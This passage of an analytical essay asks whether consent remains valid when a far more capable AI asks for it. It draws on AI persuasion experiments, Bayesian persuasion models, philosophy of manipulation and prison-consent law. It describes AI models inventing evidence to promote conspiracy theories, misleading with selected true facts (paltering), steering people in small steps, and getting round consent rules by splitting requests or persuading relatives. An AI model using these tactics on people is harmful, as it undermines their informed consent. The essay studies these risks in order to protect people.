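Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to become more persuasive in the near future, but they give three reasons why progress might slow. Developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power. Influential theories of communication hold that hard psychological limits restrict how far anyone can be persuaded. And few people may want to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a machine outside a paid experiment. This last obstacle limits political campaigns more than it limits a bank or hospital seeking consent from people who already need its services.

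The results also suggest diminishing returns. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of computing power and, in the 2026 experiments, with the logarithm of the number of factual claims. On that pattern, going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40. Since people can read only so fast, an AI whose advantage is supplying more facts will eventually reach a limit on how persuasive it can be.

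However, people who studied only human persuaders could easily have mistaken the limits of human skill for a limit on persuasion. Laypeople and debaters each varied little within their own group, with a pooled standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between individual persuaders, and coaching did not bring the debaters level with AI. These results might have suggested that the best humans were already near the maximum, but AI did considerably better by writing longer messages faster. In the 2025 experiments, the best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing. A shift of 26.5 points would move someone from clear opposition, at 25 on the scale, to just past the middle.

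Diminishing returns are less reassuring if future systems persuade differently from current ones. The experiments so far provide no evidence of the unfamiliar strategies that a superintelligence might discover. At human speed, AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the most effective instruction was to give people facts. But a curve fitted to today's models only describes how well today's methods work, so it can't rule out better ones. The plateau followed by a drop therefore remains possible, though nothing measured so far points to the drop.

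### From opinions to consent

Participants lost nothing by slightly changing their opinion about the pension age, and in the charity experiment nobody could lose more than a £1 bonus. Consent to surgery, a large loan or a lifelong commitment exposes a person to real loss. People may think harder when they have more at stake, or they may be frightened and easier to lead. The researchers warn that AI's advantage may be different for large donations or other serious decisions. The null results on supplements give some reason to expect that actions are harder to change than opinions, but the amounts of money there were also tiny.

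Averages also leave out the differences between people, which matter most for consent. An average shift of 13.9 points could mean that everyone moved by 13.9 points, or that about 28% of people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move at all. The first result might produce hardly any new agreements to a serious proposal, while the second would produce many but leave nearly three-quarters of people unmoved. In neither case could the AI get anyone it chose to agree to anything it chose. The average also doesn't measure how many people have firm reasons to refuse, which is what Grace's bank needs to know.

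The researchers, rather than the AI, assigned the policies and picked the charity. A real adviser can look for proposals that a particular person is likely to accept, so in this respect the experiments underestimate what a capable asker could do. Participants could also end the conversation after two turns. They had no outside adviser or relative to consult, which makes the experiments an overestimate.

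Better experiments could help settle whether consent weakens gradually or fails at a threshold by reporting how many people said yes, varying the stakes, and repeating requests after a refusal. They could not settle it fully, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements partly for this reason, and no ethics committee would let researchers test how many people an AI could persuade to have a needless operation.

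## Agreement won by true statements alone

In an online discussion of superintelligence, one participant suggested that a system built to seek uncoerced consent might not use its power to get round people's objections. Another was less hopeful, arguing that even if designers banned lies, threats and addiction, the system could present its plan so that people would accept it fairly easily. It could explain something alien with a clear analogy, or lead people towards it slowly, in easy steps.

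The critic meant a strict ban that covered lies by omission as well as outright lies. The other participant accepted the argument and added that such a system might win agreement by methods that would horrify people if they had ever thought of them, but doubted that this horror would be reason enough to rule the methods out.

That doubt is partly right. Dissecting the dead once horrified many people, and surgery would be far worse without it. Still, someone who would object to a method if she knew about it hasn't accepted being influenced that way. One test is whether the method still works once the persuader admits to it. An analogy still helps after a teacher says he chose it to make an idea easy to grasp. Flattery usually stops working when the flatterer explains what he is doing. A rule based on this test would exclude much hidden influence, but a persuader can also steer someone who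 knows exactly what he is doing.

### A judge who reasons correctly

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of his investigation, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

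If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. His best investigation flags every guilty defendant and flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

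However the prosecutor investigates, the judge's confidence in guilt must average 30% across all defendants, because 30% of them are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, a perfect investigation makes her certain that 30 are guilty, although she would convict at 50% confidence. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that leaves her 50% confident in the guilt of 60 defendants and certain that the other 40 are innocent. This keeps the average at 30%, and he loses no convictions by clearing the 40 because she would have acquitted them anyway.

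More generally, if a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts when at least *t* confident of guilt, where *t* is greater than *p*, the prosecutor can get at most a share *p*/*t* of defendants convicted. The table shows how this maximum falls as the standard gets stricter when *p* is 30%.

| Confidence the judge requires | Highest share of defendants convicted | Innocent people convicted per 100 defendants |
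|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 75% | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.3 |

So a prosecutor has little room to sway a judge who must be nearly certain before she convicts. But if evidence that strong is unobtainable, she acquits everybody, including the guilty.

At the 50% standard, the investigation benefits only the prosecutor. Without it, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent people. She is still right about 70 people with it, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

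A clinic that makes money from an operation could design its screening test the way the prosecutor designs the investigation. Suppose 30% of its patients would benefit from the operation, and patients agree to it when their chance of benefit reaches 50%. The clinic tells patients their results and how often the test is wrong. Sixty in every hundred agree, and half of those have an operation that doesn't help them.

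Each patient knows that the chance is 50% and accepts it, so it is hard to find a flaw in any single patient's consent. Duties of disclosure usually concern what the party asking for consent knows, and the clinic has withheld nothing it knows. Its power comes from deciding what to find out. If it could have run a perfect test for the same price, its patients can fairly complain about its research, but not about its honesty. A much more capable party would usually control both the research and the conversation.

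The same mathematics limits how often persuasion can succeed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would work better for the prosecutor against this judge, even one that let him lie. If only 5% of an adviser's proposals are good, and his client Grace knows this and agrees only when she is at least 90% confident, he can persuade her at most 5.6% of the time, however clever he is. The adviser with 50 presentations did much better than such a limit allows because Grace responded to each presentation as if he hadn't picked it for her.

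That limit is reassuring only for people who reason like the judge. She knows how likely guilt is at the outset, knows exactly how the prosecutor chose his evidence, and draws the right conclusion from it. Some institutions try to create these conditions. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A person talking to a far more capable system would seldom know how it chose what to tell her.

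### What silence gives away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that a sceptical listener can take power away from a truthful persuader, even one who, unlike the prosecutor, can hide evidence. In its model, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may report them exactly, describe them vaguely or say nothing, but he can't report anything false.

Suppose used cars have inspection scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each dealer knows his car's score. If no dealer shows his score, buyers expect a 3, so dealers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs. The remaining cars then average 2, so dealers with a 3 show theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so dealers with a 2 do the same. Only dealers with a 1 have no reason to show their scores, so buyers conclude that any hidden score is a 1.

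In Milgrom's proof, a salesman can always reveal everything, so he never lets a buyer value his product at less than its data justify. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they never value a product too low, they can't value any product too high either. The buyer's suspicion therefore forces the salesman to disclose everything that matters to her decision.

This result is attractive for consent because a patient wouldn't need to know as much as her surgeon, as long as she assumed the worst about whatever he left out. But it holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom points out that this in effect means she can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

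Silence is harder to interpret when the seller may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't distinguish bad results from missing ones. If half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive, then one in six products whose sellers say nothing is good. A seller with a bad product benefits because buyers must give it that one-in-six chance, however well they reason.

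This excuse would be weaker for a very capable system. If everyone knew it could answer a medical question in seconds, leaving the answer out would look suspicious. But a patient would notice the omission only if she had thought of the question, and she may not know that a certain side effect is possible.

The buyer's limited attention is the other weak point. In a second version of the model, she can take in only a few of the salesman's data points, and he reports the most favourable ones. She knows this and assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst item he reported. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from all the data.

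In an invented example, Grace can take in five facts about an investment. Each fact has a 60% chance of being favourable if the investment is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. Good and bad investments are equally common. Her adviser tells her five favourable facts, all true, and the table shows how much weaker this evidence is when he had more facts to pick from.

| Facts the adviser could choose from | Chance that a good investment has five favourable facts | Chance that a bad investment has them | Chance that the investment is good |
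|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 88% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 36.7% | 69% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94.9% | 51% |

Five good facts are strong evidence if the adviser had only five to choose from. If he had twenty, he could nearly always have found five good ones, so Grace learns almost nothing from hearing them. She hears the same five sentences in both cases, and if she ignores how he selected them, she will be 88% confident in both. To discount the facts correctly, she has to know how many he searched through, and a more capable adviser can search through more.

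People often don't allow enough for what they aren't told. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers underestimated how unfavourable the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who buys fruit from the same stall every week gets that feedback, but a patient who consents to having her appendix out doesn't, because she does so only once.

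Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding an informant can leave the listener worse off, because each informant may disclose less if others are disclosing too. A second opinion is safest when the person giving it has some reason to make the effort.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

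These models assume that people reason well, apart from limits on what they know or can take in. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

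| Model and instructions | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of claims rated false when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard model, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

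When the AI could invent evidence, it argued for and against the participants' theories about equally well. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI could usually push people away from the truth about as easily as towards it. Telling the AI to be accurate made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories and had no clear effect on how well it argued against them.

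Part of that drop came from conversations in which the AI argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the restricted model made no real attempt to do so. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was roughly 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failures to comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered about as much.

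The third experiment is an imperfect test of persuasion by truth alone, because about one claim in seventeen was still false, according to another AI with access to the web, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment. Other results support its finding, however. In all three experiments, conversations in the most accurate quarter still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

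Costello and colleagues call it paltering when a persuader uses true statements to create a false impression. The persuader can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true claims side by side so that the listener draws a false conclusion. For example, someone promoting a theory about a secret government experiment might mention real experiments that governments once concealed, and a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

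That is a serious weakness, because corrections worked well in these experiments. After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, an AI rebutted its false claims in another conversation, and average belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. To correct someone who misleads with true statements, a person has to know what was left out and why it matters.

A fourth experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. About 41% of the claims Claude made for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. This fits the earlier finding that, for a given number of claims, making more of them false doesn't increase persuasion.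 The researchers didn't test these models under the rule that weakened GPT-4o, so it isn't known how well they could mislead people using only true statements.

Conspiracy theories are also an unusually favourable case for a rule against false statements, because most of them are false and little true evidence supports them. The restricted model lost little persuasiveness when it argued against the theories, since the facts were mostly on its side. A proposed operation or loan normally has real advantages as well as drawbacks, so someone seeking consent can find plenty of accurate things to say in its favour. The rule may therefore limit persuasion least in decisions where people give consent.

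People were more cautious about acting on their new beliefs than about adopting them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by fewer than nine points with Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may have wanted more than a plausible conversation before sharing a post because it could embarrass them. A patient deciding whether to agree to an operation might be similarly cautious, though perhaps less so because she often answers in private and to someone she wants to please.

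Some participants were much easier to sway than others. The difference between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points in the least easily swayed quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most easily swayed. People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in both directions, while frequent AI users were harder to sway. These results don't establish whether experience with AI makes people harder to sway.

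### Whether good reasons can wrong the listener

Many philosophers would see nothing wrong with a persuader who offers only good reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people by appealing to their capacity for reason. The paper also quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that in ideal deliberation "no force except that of the better argument" should count.

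On this view, being persuaded by good reasons is a model case of autonomous choice. A surgeon who explains an operation well gets better consent than one who explains it badly. A far more capable explainer might get better consent still, and there would then be no reason to expect the validity of consent, *V*, to fall as the gap in ability grows. Anyone who argues that a wide gap by itself invalidates consent has to explain why a person can't validly consent when the best teacher she ever had asks her to.

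Rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. A palterer uses relevant, true facts to give a false overall impression. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise while shaming a client about his body.

They also accept that rational persuasion can do harm because of what the listener doesn't know. For example, someone may rationally persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal when the carer has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If the persuader knew about the allergy, most people would stop calling it rational persuasion, even though every word would be the same.

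The philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can itself be disrespectful. Suppose Rosa has just learned that she needs an operation and wants an evening to think. Her surgeon doubts that she will weigh things properly, so he goes through every argument for operating before she can start. Even if his arguments are sound, on Tsai's view he can wrong her, because he acts from distrust of her judgement and crowds out her own thinking. If he were a vastly better reasoner than Rosa, his distrust might be well founded, but she would still lose the chance to work through the decision herself. Her consent may be valid even so, because Tsai's argument is mainly about respect, and a person can validly agree to something put to her rudely.

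Moti Gorin, another philosopher, argues that manipulation can work without bypassing or damaging anyone's reasoning. A manipulator can offer good reasons without caring whether they are good. A politician who makes a sound case for a flood barrier only because it polls well would have made an unsound case if that had polled better. The voters who believe him have reasoned correctly, but they are lucky that the sound case was the one that polled well. The same is true of the earlier system, in which a reward model picked the most persuasive reply. Because the system selected for persuasiveness, the winning reply was sound only by coincidence, unless soundness itself made replies more persuasive.

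Gorin's account helps explain why an asker's aims matter even when all its statements are true. If an investment turns out to be bad, an adviser who looks for the best investment and then explains it will stop recommending that one, while an adviser who looks for agreement will find other true things to say in its favor. Grace might hear identical words from both, but only the first adviser's words are a reliable guide to what she should do.

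A listener who can't tell good arguments from bad ones might do well to ignore both. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander defends something like this in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He describes reading unorthodox accounts of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals equally convincing, and so on. He concluded that in such a field his sense of being convinced was no guide to the truth, and that he did better to stick with what experts generally believed. A person is right to refuse to follow an argument she can't fault if she would find a bad one just as hard to fault, even though her refusal may look unreasonable.

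The conspiracy experiments give her some support. Participants rated the arguments of the model without safeguards as stronger when it promoted a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.84), although it made far more false claims when promoting. They thought it equally unbiased in both cases. But in the same experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Good arguments may have some advantage in changing people's minds a great deal.

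Alexander's policy also has a drawback. A patient who never lets an argument persuade her will refuse good treatments along with bad ones, unless someone she trusts can judge them for her. Alexander could defer to experts on questions of history, but when the persuader knows more than every expert, following his policy means leaving things as they are.

None of these philosophers says directly when true statements make consent invalid. Bromwich and Millum (2018) come closer in *Lies, Control, and Consent*. They object to lying and to the oncologist's leaving out a risk in Miguel's case for the same reason: both control the patient's decision. If such control invalidates consent, then paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, should invalidate it as surely as lying does.

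They reject a broader view that Dougherty once held, on which consent covers an act only if the person would still be happy to go along with it knowing all its features. They argue that this would require two near strangers about to have sex to spend an hour or more checking for facts that either might consider a deal breaker, which seems far too much to ask. But that burden doesn't excuse a system that already knows the deal breakers, just as it wouldn't excuse an oncologist who could foresee Miguel's reaction to the beard.

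Their other objection concerns agreements that people later regret. In one case, a married man tells a woman that he is married. She disapproves of adultery but sleeps with him anyway, and feels terrible afterwards. Bromwich and Millum think her consent was valid and she simply regrets her choice. So if a truthful system persuades a person to accept something that later horrifies her, her horror doesn't prove that her consent was invalid. She would have to object to how the system got her agreement.

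### Selection, framing, pace and checking

Selecting which true facts to present does the most damage to consent, because a listener can't correct for facts she has never heard of. A ban on false statements doesn't prevent this. A duty to present the best case against a proposal would help more, and a duty to say how many facts the asker searched through would let her discount what she hears. Neither duty would have stopped the clinic with the convenient screening test. Stopping it would require a rule about which questions the stronger party must investigate, or an independent body to investigate them.

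Framing changes how the same facts affect people's decisions. A surgeon can say that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 die. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so fewer patients are likely to agree when they hear the second description. A patient can easily convert one figure into the other, but she can't do this with an analogy, which isn't true or false in the way a survival rate is. An analogy emphasizes some features of an unfamiliar thing and hides others, and only someone who understands the thing can judge whether it emphasizes the right ones.

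One way to check for both selection and framing is to change the presentation and see whether the answer changes. If Grace agrees when she hears the advantages first and refuses when she hears the drawbacks first, the order determined her answer. Agreement that survives a change of order, a different analogy and a hostile summary depends less on the presenter's choices. Someone other than the person seeking agreement should write the alternative versions.

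A persuader can go too fast for anyone to keep up. In the experiment restricted to accurate arguments, the median conversation lasted just over five minutes, and the AI made about twelve checkable claims relevant to the theory. It wrote about ten words for every one the participant wrote. More time would help listeners keep up, as long as they could spend it away from the persuader.

A persuader can also work gradually, as the critic in the online discussion feared. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions let AI systems persuade people in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. Suppose Grace will accept any plan within 5 points of what she currently considers normal, and that whatever she accepts becomes normal. After 20 steps she could be 100 points from where she began, although at the start she would have refused any plan more than 5 points away.

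An argument made in small steps can mislead even when each step is reasonable. If it has 20 independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. A listener who accepts each step may not notice how much doubt has built up. Mathematics teachers also proceed by small steps, but their students can go back over the steps and test them, and they end up able to judge things they couldn't have judged at the beginning. An asker who states the conclusion at the start and lets the listener return to any step is much closer to the teacher.

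The risk in agreement won by true statements depends on whether the listener, or someone on her side, can check what she is told. A patient who can look up a side effect the surgeon left out, restate the survival rate as a death rate and take a week to think has little to fear from a truthful surgeon, however persuasive. If no one can check, the surgeon's honesty protects her only from falsehoods, and her agreement depends on which truths the surgeon chose to tell her.

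## Rules that void consent because of who is asking

When nobody can check how someone obtained consent, lawmakers can decide in advance that it won't count. American law does this in prisons. A guard charged with having sex with a prisoner can't use the prisoner's willingness as a defense, because the crime depends on the guard's authority and not on how the prisoner came to agree. This is a bright-line rule, like an age of majority, but it depends on the relationship between two people rather than on one person's abilities.

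### Three ways to discount a yes

Section 2243(b) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a federal crime to knowingly have sex with someone who is in official detention and under one's custodial, supervisory or disciplinary authority. The section doesn't mention consent. The only defence it lists is a reasonable mistake about a minor's age, which doesn't help a guard accused of having sex with an adult prisoner. Marriage was also a defence until Congress removed it in 2022. The maximum sentence is 15 years, compared with life for the separate offence of sex without the other person's consent, so Congress could punish the abuse of authority without treating every case as rape.

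American rules on research with prisoners keep the requirement of consent but limit what researchers may propose. The regulations of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) start from the worry that imprisonment could affect a person's ability to make a truly voluntary decision. Apart from some exempt studies, research that the department conducts or supports must fall into one of a few categories:

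- the causes and effects of imprisonment and criminal behaviour, at minimal risk;
- prisons as institutions, or prisoners as prisoners, also at minimal risk;
- conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis;
- practices with a reasonable chance of improving the participant's own health.

A 2003 waiver also allows prisoners to join some epidemiological research. A prisoner can't join a study outside the permitted categories, even if she wants to and has thought about it carefully.

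A review board must also approve each study. Most of its members must have no other connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. The board checks that volunteers outside prison would accept similar risks and that parole boards will ignore participation. It also checks that the advantages of taking part aren't so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. A payment that a free volunteer would hardly notice might fail this test in a prison where a day's work earns very little.

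Recital 43 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the regulation, advises against relying on consent to use personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, especially if the organisation is a public authority. This applies to specific cases in which the circumstances make free consent unlikely, so somebody still has to examine the circumstances rather than reject consent solely because the organisation is powerful.

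In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a case about whether users can freely consent to a dominant company's use of their data. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites without their consent. The Court held that a company's market dominance doesn't by itself prevent users from giving valid consent, but it is an important factor, and the company must prove that the consent was free. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service without those uses.

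The Court's solution is to improve the weaker party's alternatives. This makes sense for market power, because a user with a decent alternative has less need to accept the company's terms. It would help less when one party is much more persuasive, since a good enough persuader can also steer people's choices among the alternatives.

### One relationship under different tests

American prisoners can also sue officials for damages under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The prisoner's consent may matter in these lawsuits, and federal appeals courts disagree about how to treat it.

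In 2012, the Ninth Circuit reinstated the claim of an Idaho prisoner who said that a guard had groped him after he tried to end their romantic but nonsexual relationship. The Los Angeles Times' *Court reinstates inmate's sex claim against guard* (2012) reports the judges' view that the imbalance of power makes it "difficult to discern consent from coercion". They decided to presume that the prisoner hadn't consented unless the defence could show that there were no coercive factors, which would include threats and might include favours or privileges. The Tenth Circuit does not presume a lack of consent. Judge Carson, writing for that court in 2025, accepted that prison makes consent hard to assess but still treated the prisoner's consent as the deciding question. The court nevertheless allowed her claim to proceed.

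The Seventh Circuit's *Walton v. Nehls* (2025) is a difficult case for any of these tests. David Walton, a Wisconsin prisoner, described a three-month relationship with a prison nurse, Ashley Nehls, who denied it. He said they kissed almost every day, that he sometimes started it, and that she brought him sweets, a mobile phone and an antidepressant nobody had prescribed for him, and never asked for anything in return. He consistently called the relationship consensual, but he also said it had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and led him to harm himself. The judges thought a presumption of nonconsent might well be the best approach, but they ruled against Walton because Nehls could have rebutted it with Walton's own evidence.

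All 50 states make sexual activity between prison officials and prisoners a crime regardless of consent. Consent that defeats a prisoner's claim for damages would therefore be no defence to a criminal charge. The Seventh Circuit judges considered an equally strict constitutional rule, that a prisoner can never consent to a relationship with an official. They were wary because future cases might involve unforeseen facts, and only a constitutional amendment can reverse some Eighth Amendment rulings. A legislature can amend a criminal statute much more easily, so it is freer to adopt a simple rule and correct it later.

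### The case for rules

Lawyers call a test such as "freely given in all the circumstances" a standard. Applying one means reconstructing what happened between two people, often from little more than their testimony. Under the custody rule, a prosecutor has to prove the sexual act, the detention and the defendant's authority over the detainee, and prison records are usually enough to prove the last two.

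Rules are also more predictable. Under a bright-line rule, a guard knows beforehand that he must not start a relationship with a prisoner. If the law depended on whether the prisoner was really free to refuse, the guard could persuade himself that his relationship was an exception.

A ban prevents some relationships that both people would have chosen freely, while case-by-case review allows some that resulted from pressure. Angela Richardson, an Arkansas prisoner, lost her Eighth Amendment claim because she hadn't alleged that her sexual contact with a guard was nonconsensual. In a petition to the Supreme Court, her lawyers at Hogan Lovells (2025) say that the guard pursued her, exploited her fear of other officers, and gave her privileges and protection. This is only her side's account, but if it is accurate, the courts dismissed her claim despite the kind of pressure that makes consent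 in prison doubtful.

A ban does the least harm when the forbidden act has little legitimate use. The Ninth Circuit (2026) notes that a guard's physical contact with a prisoner can serve legitimate custodial purposes, so no sensible rule could forbid all touching. Guards don't need to have sex with prisoners to do their jobs, so banning it doesn't interfere with the prison's work. Requests from AI systems will often be more like touching, since some will be abusive but many will be useful.

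### When the reviewer is outmatched too

A judge who reviews a prisoner's consent is usually at least as capable as the guard who obtained it. This may not be true when consent is obtained by an AI system far more capable than people. The reviewer would have to rely partly on the system's explanations and partly on the testimony of the person who agreed. That person might sincerely say that nobody pressured her, because the system persuaded her without any threats or favours that the reviewer could find. A presumption of nonconsent would then give little protection, since the system's operator could easily show there were no coercive factors.

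An invented example shows when this favours a ban. Suppose 1,000 people agree to proposals from an AI system, and 700 of their agreements are valid. Acting on an invalid agreement does 5 units of harm, and blocking a valid one loses 1 unit of benefit. Each review uses resources worth 0.2 units. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the valid agreements and misses a share *m* of the invalid ones, the total loss from case-by-case review is 1,500*m* + 270 units. A ban needs no review and does no harm, but it loses all 700 units of benefit.

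| Invalid agreements the reviewer misses | Cost of case-by-case review | Cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 420 | 700 |
| 25% | 645 | 700 |
| 30% | 720 | 700 |
| 60% | 1,170 | 700 |

The ban becomes the better policy once the reviewer misses about 29% of the invalid agreements. A gradual decline in the reviewer's ability to detect them can end in an abrupt change of policy, as with Grace's bank.

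But a more capable system may also offer people more. If each valid agreement is worth 3 units instead of 1, the ban causes a loss of 2,100 units, while review causes a loss of only 1,910 even when the reviewer misses every invalid agreement. Accepting everything without review would cause an even smaller loss of 1,500. A wider gap therefore supports a ban only if the benefits people would lose are small compared with the harm the ban prevents.

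A very capable system might also find ways around a rule. If a ban covered loans above a certain size, the system could propose several smaller ones, and if it could not ask for something itself, it might persuade a relative to ask. Somebody has to decide whether this breaks the rule, and the system might outmatch that person too. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by basing the rule on a fact that the stronger party can't easily change or disguise. They can also back up the rule with a broader standard, as Congress does by punishing sex without consent even where the guard has no authority over the victim.

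### Blaming the asker without doubting the choice

Lawmakers can restrict the stronger party without believing that the weaker party's choice was defective. In *Consent and Coercion*, Ferzan (2018) builds on work by the legal scholar Mitchell Berman to separate the question of whether the person applying pressure is to blame from the question of whether the pressure left too little choice for the agreement to count.

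In Ferzan's example, Ferris threatens to flush Cameron's goldfish down the toilet unless Cameron hands over the keys to his father's Ferrari. Cameron could refuse, and his father wouldn't excuse him for giving in. His choice is free enough, but Ferris still acts wrongly by making the threat. Choices can also be severely constrained when nobody is to blame, as when a driver may have to run over two people to escape a falling rock.

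Ferzan argues that Ferris shouldn't drive the car even though Cameron could have refused. Ferzan applies the old legal maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong to people who obtain consent through wrongful threats. The consent may be free enough to waive a right, but the person who made the threat must not take advantage of it. Ferzan regards doing so as a separate wrong, which may be less serious than acting without any effective consent. Dougherty would also stop Ferris from appealing to Cameron's yes, but because Ferris's conduct made the consent invalid.

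The distinction helps justify the custody rule. A guard can deserve punishment for using his position to seek sex even if a particular prisoner chose freely. The rule goes further than Ferzan's argument, though, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the guard threatened anyone. Ferzan limits the article to threats and says exploitation and deception each need their own analysis.

The article also argues that the relationship helps determine which kinds of pressure are wrong, and this can close part of the gap. An employer may threaten to dismiss someone for playing video games but not for supporting the wrong basketball team. As the Seventh Circuit observes, prisoners depend on officials for their safety, food, medical care and contact with their families. A request for sex from an official with that much control may be improper pressure even if he never mentions any of these things.

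A rule for AI could rest on similar grounds. Suppose a company's system reads a customer's private messages, learns that she agrees to things when she is lonely, and waits until she is lonely to offer her a loan. Lawmakers could forbid this as an unfair way to obtain consent, and they wouldn't need to prove that most customers were unable to refuse. This justification doesn't apply to a system that explains its proposals honestly and exploits nobody. A ban on that system would have to rest on the risk that people agree to things they shouldn't, and lawmakers would need evidence of how large that risk is.

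### Whether such rules demote the weaker party

Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, object to the common explanation that rules like these exist because the weaker party couldn't really consent. In one of their cases, Taylor, a 20-year-old student, has an affair with Gregory, a professor in his mid-forties who has cultivated her admiration with increasingly personal messages. She wants the affair and enjoys it. Rees and Ichikawa think that she consented, but that Gregory seriously wrongs her and universities have good reason to prohibit such relationships.

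Rees and Ichikawa use the term *agential demotion* for treating someone who can consent as though she can't. Suppose Taylor later recognises that Gregory wronged her. If the only available explanation is that she couldn't consent, she has to give up either her belief that he wronged her or her view of herself as a competent adult. They worry that she may then start to distrust her own desires and leave decisions to other people.

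Rees and Ichikawa suspect that people who call Taylor competent in general but incompetent to decide about professors draw the boundaries of that incompetence to fit the relationships they already consider wrong. If so, the incompetence can't explain why those relationships are wrong. Rees and Ichikawa also argue that willing agreement must make some moral difference, because otherwise going ahead with it would be no better than going ahead after a refusal.

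The law often avoids this mistake by making consent legally irrelevant without treating it as absent. Rees and Ichikawa point out that Canada's criminal code says the consent of people under 16 is no defence to certain offences, but doesn't declare them incapable of consenting to sex. The US Justice Department's *Sexual Abuse Of A Minor Or A Ward*, an archived guide for prosecutors, likewise explains that the federal offence against minors covers conduct that both people engage in willingly.

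A university can also direct its rule at Gregory alone, dismissing him for the affair without punishing Taylor or judging her competence. Rees and Ichikawa suggest that teachers have special duties of care towards their students, and they cite evidence that graduate students who had such relationships judged the relationships more harshly in retrospect. Under such a rule, the weaker party's refusals still count.

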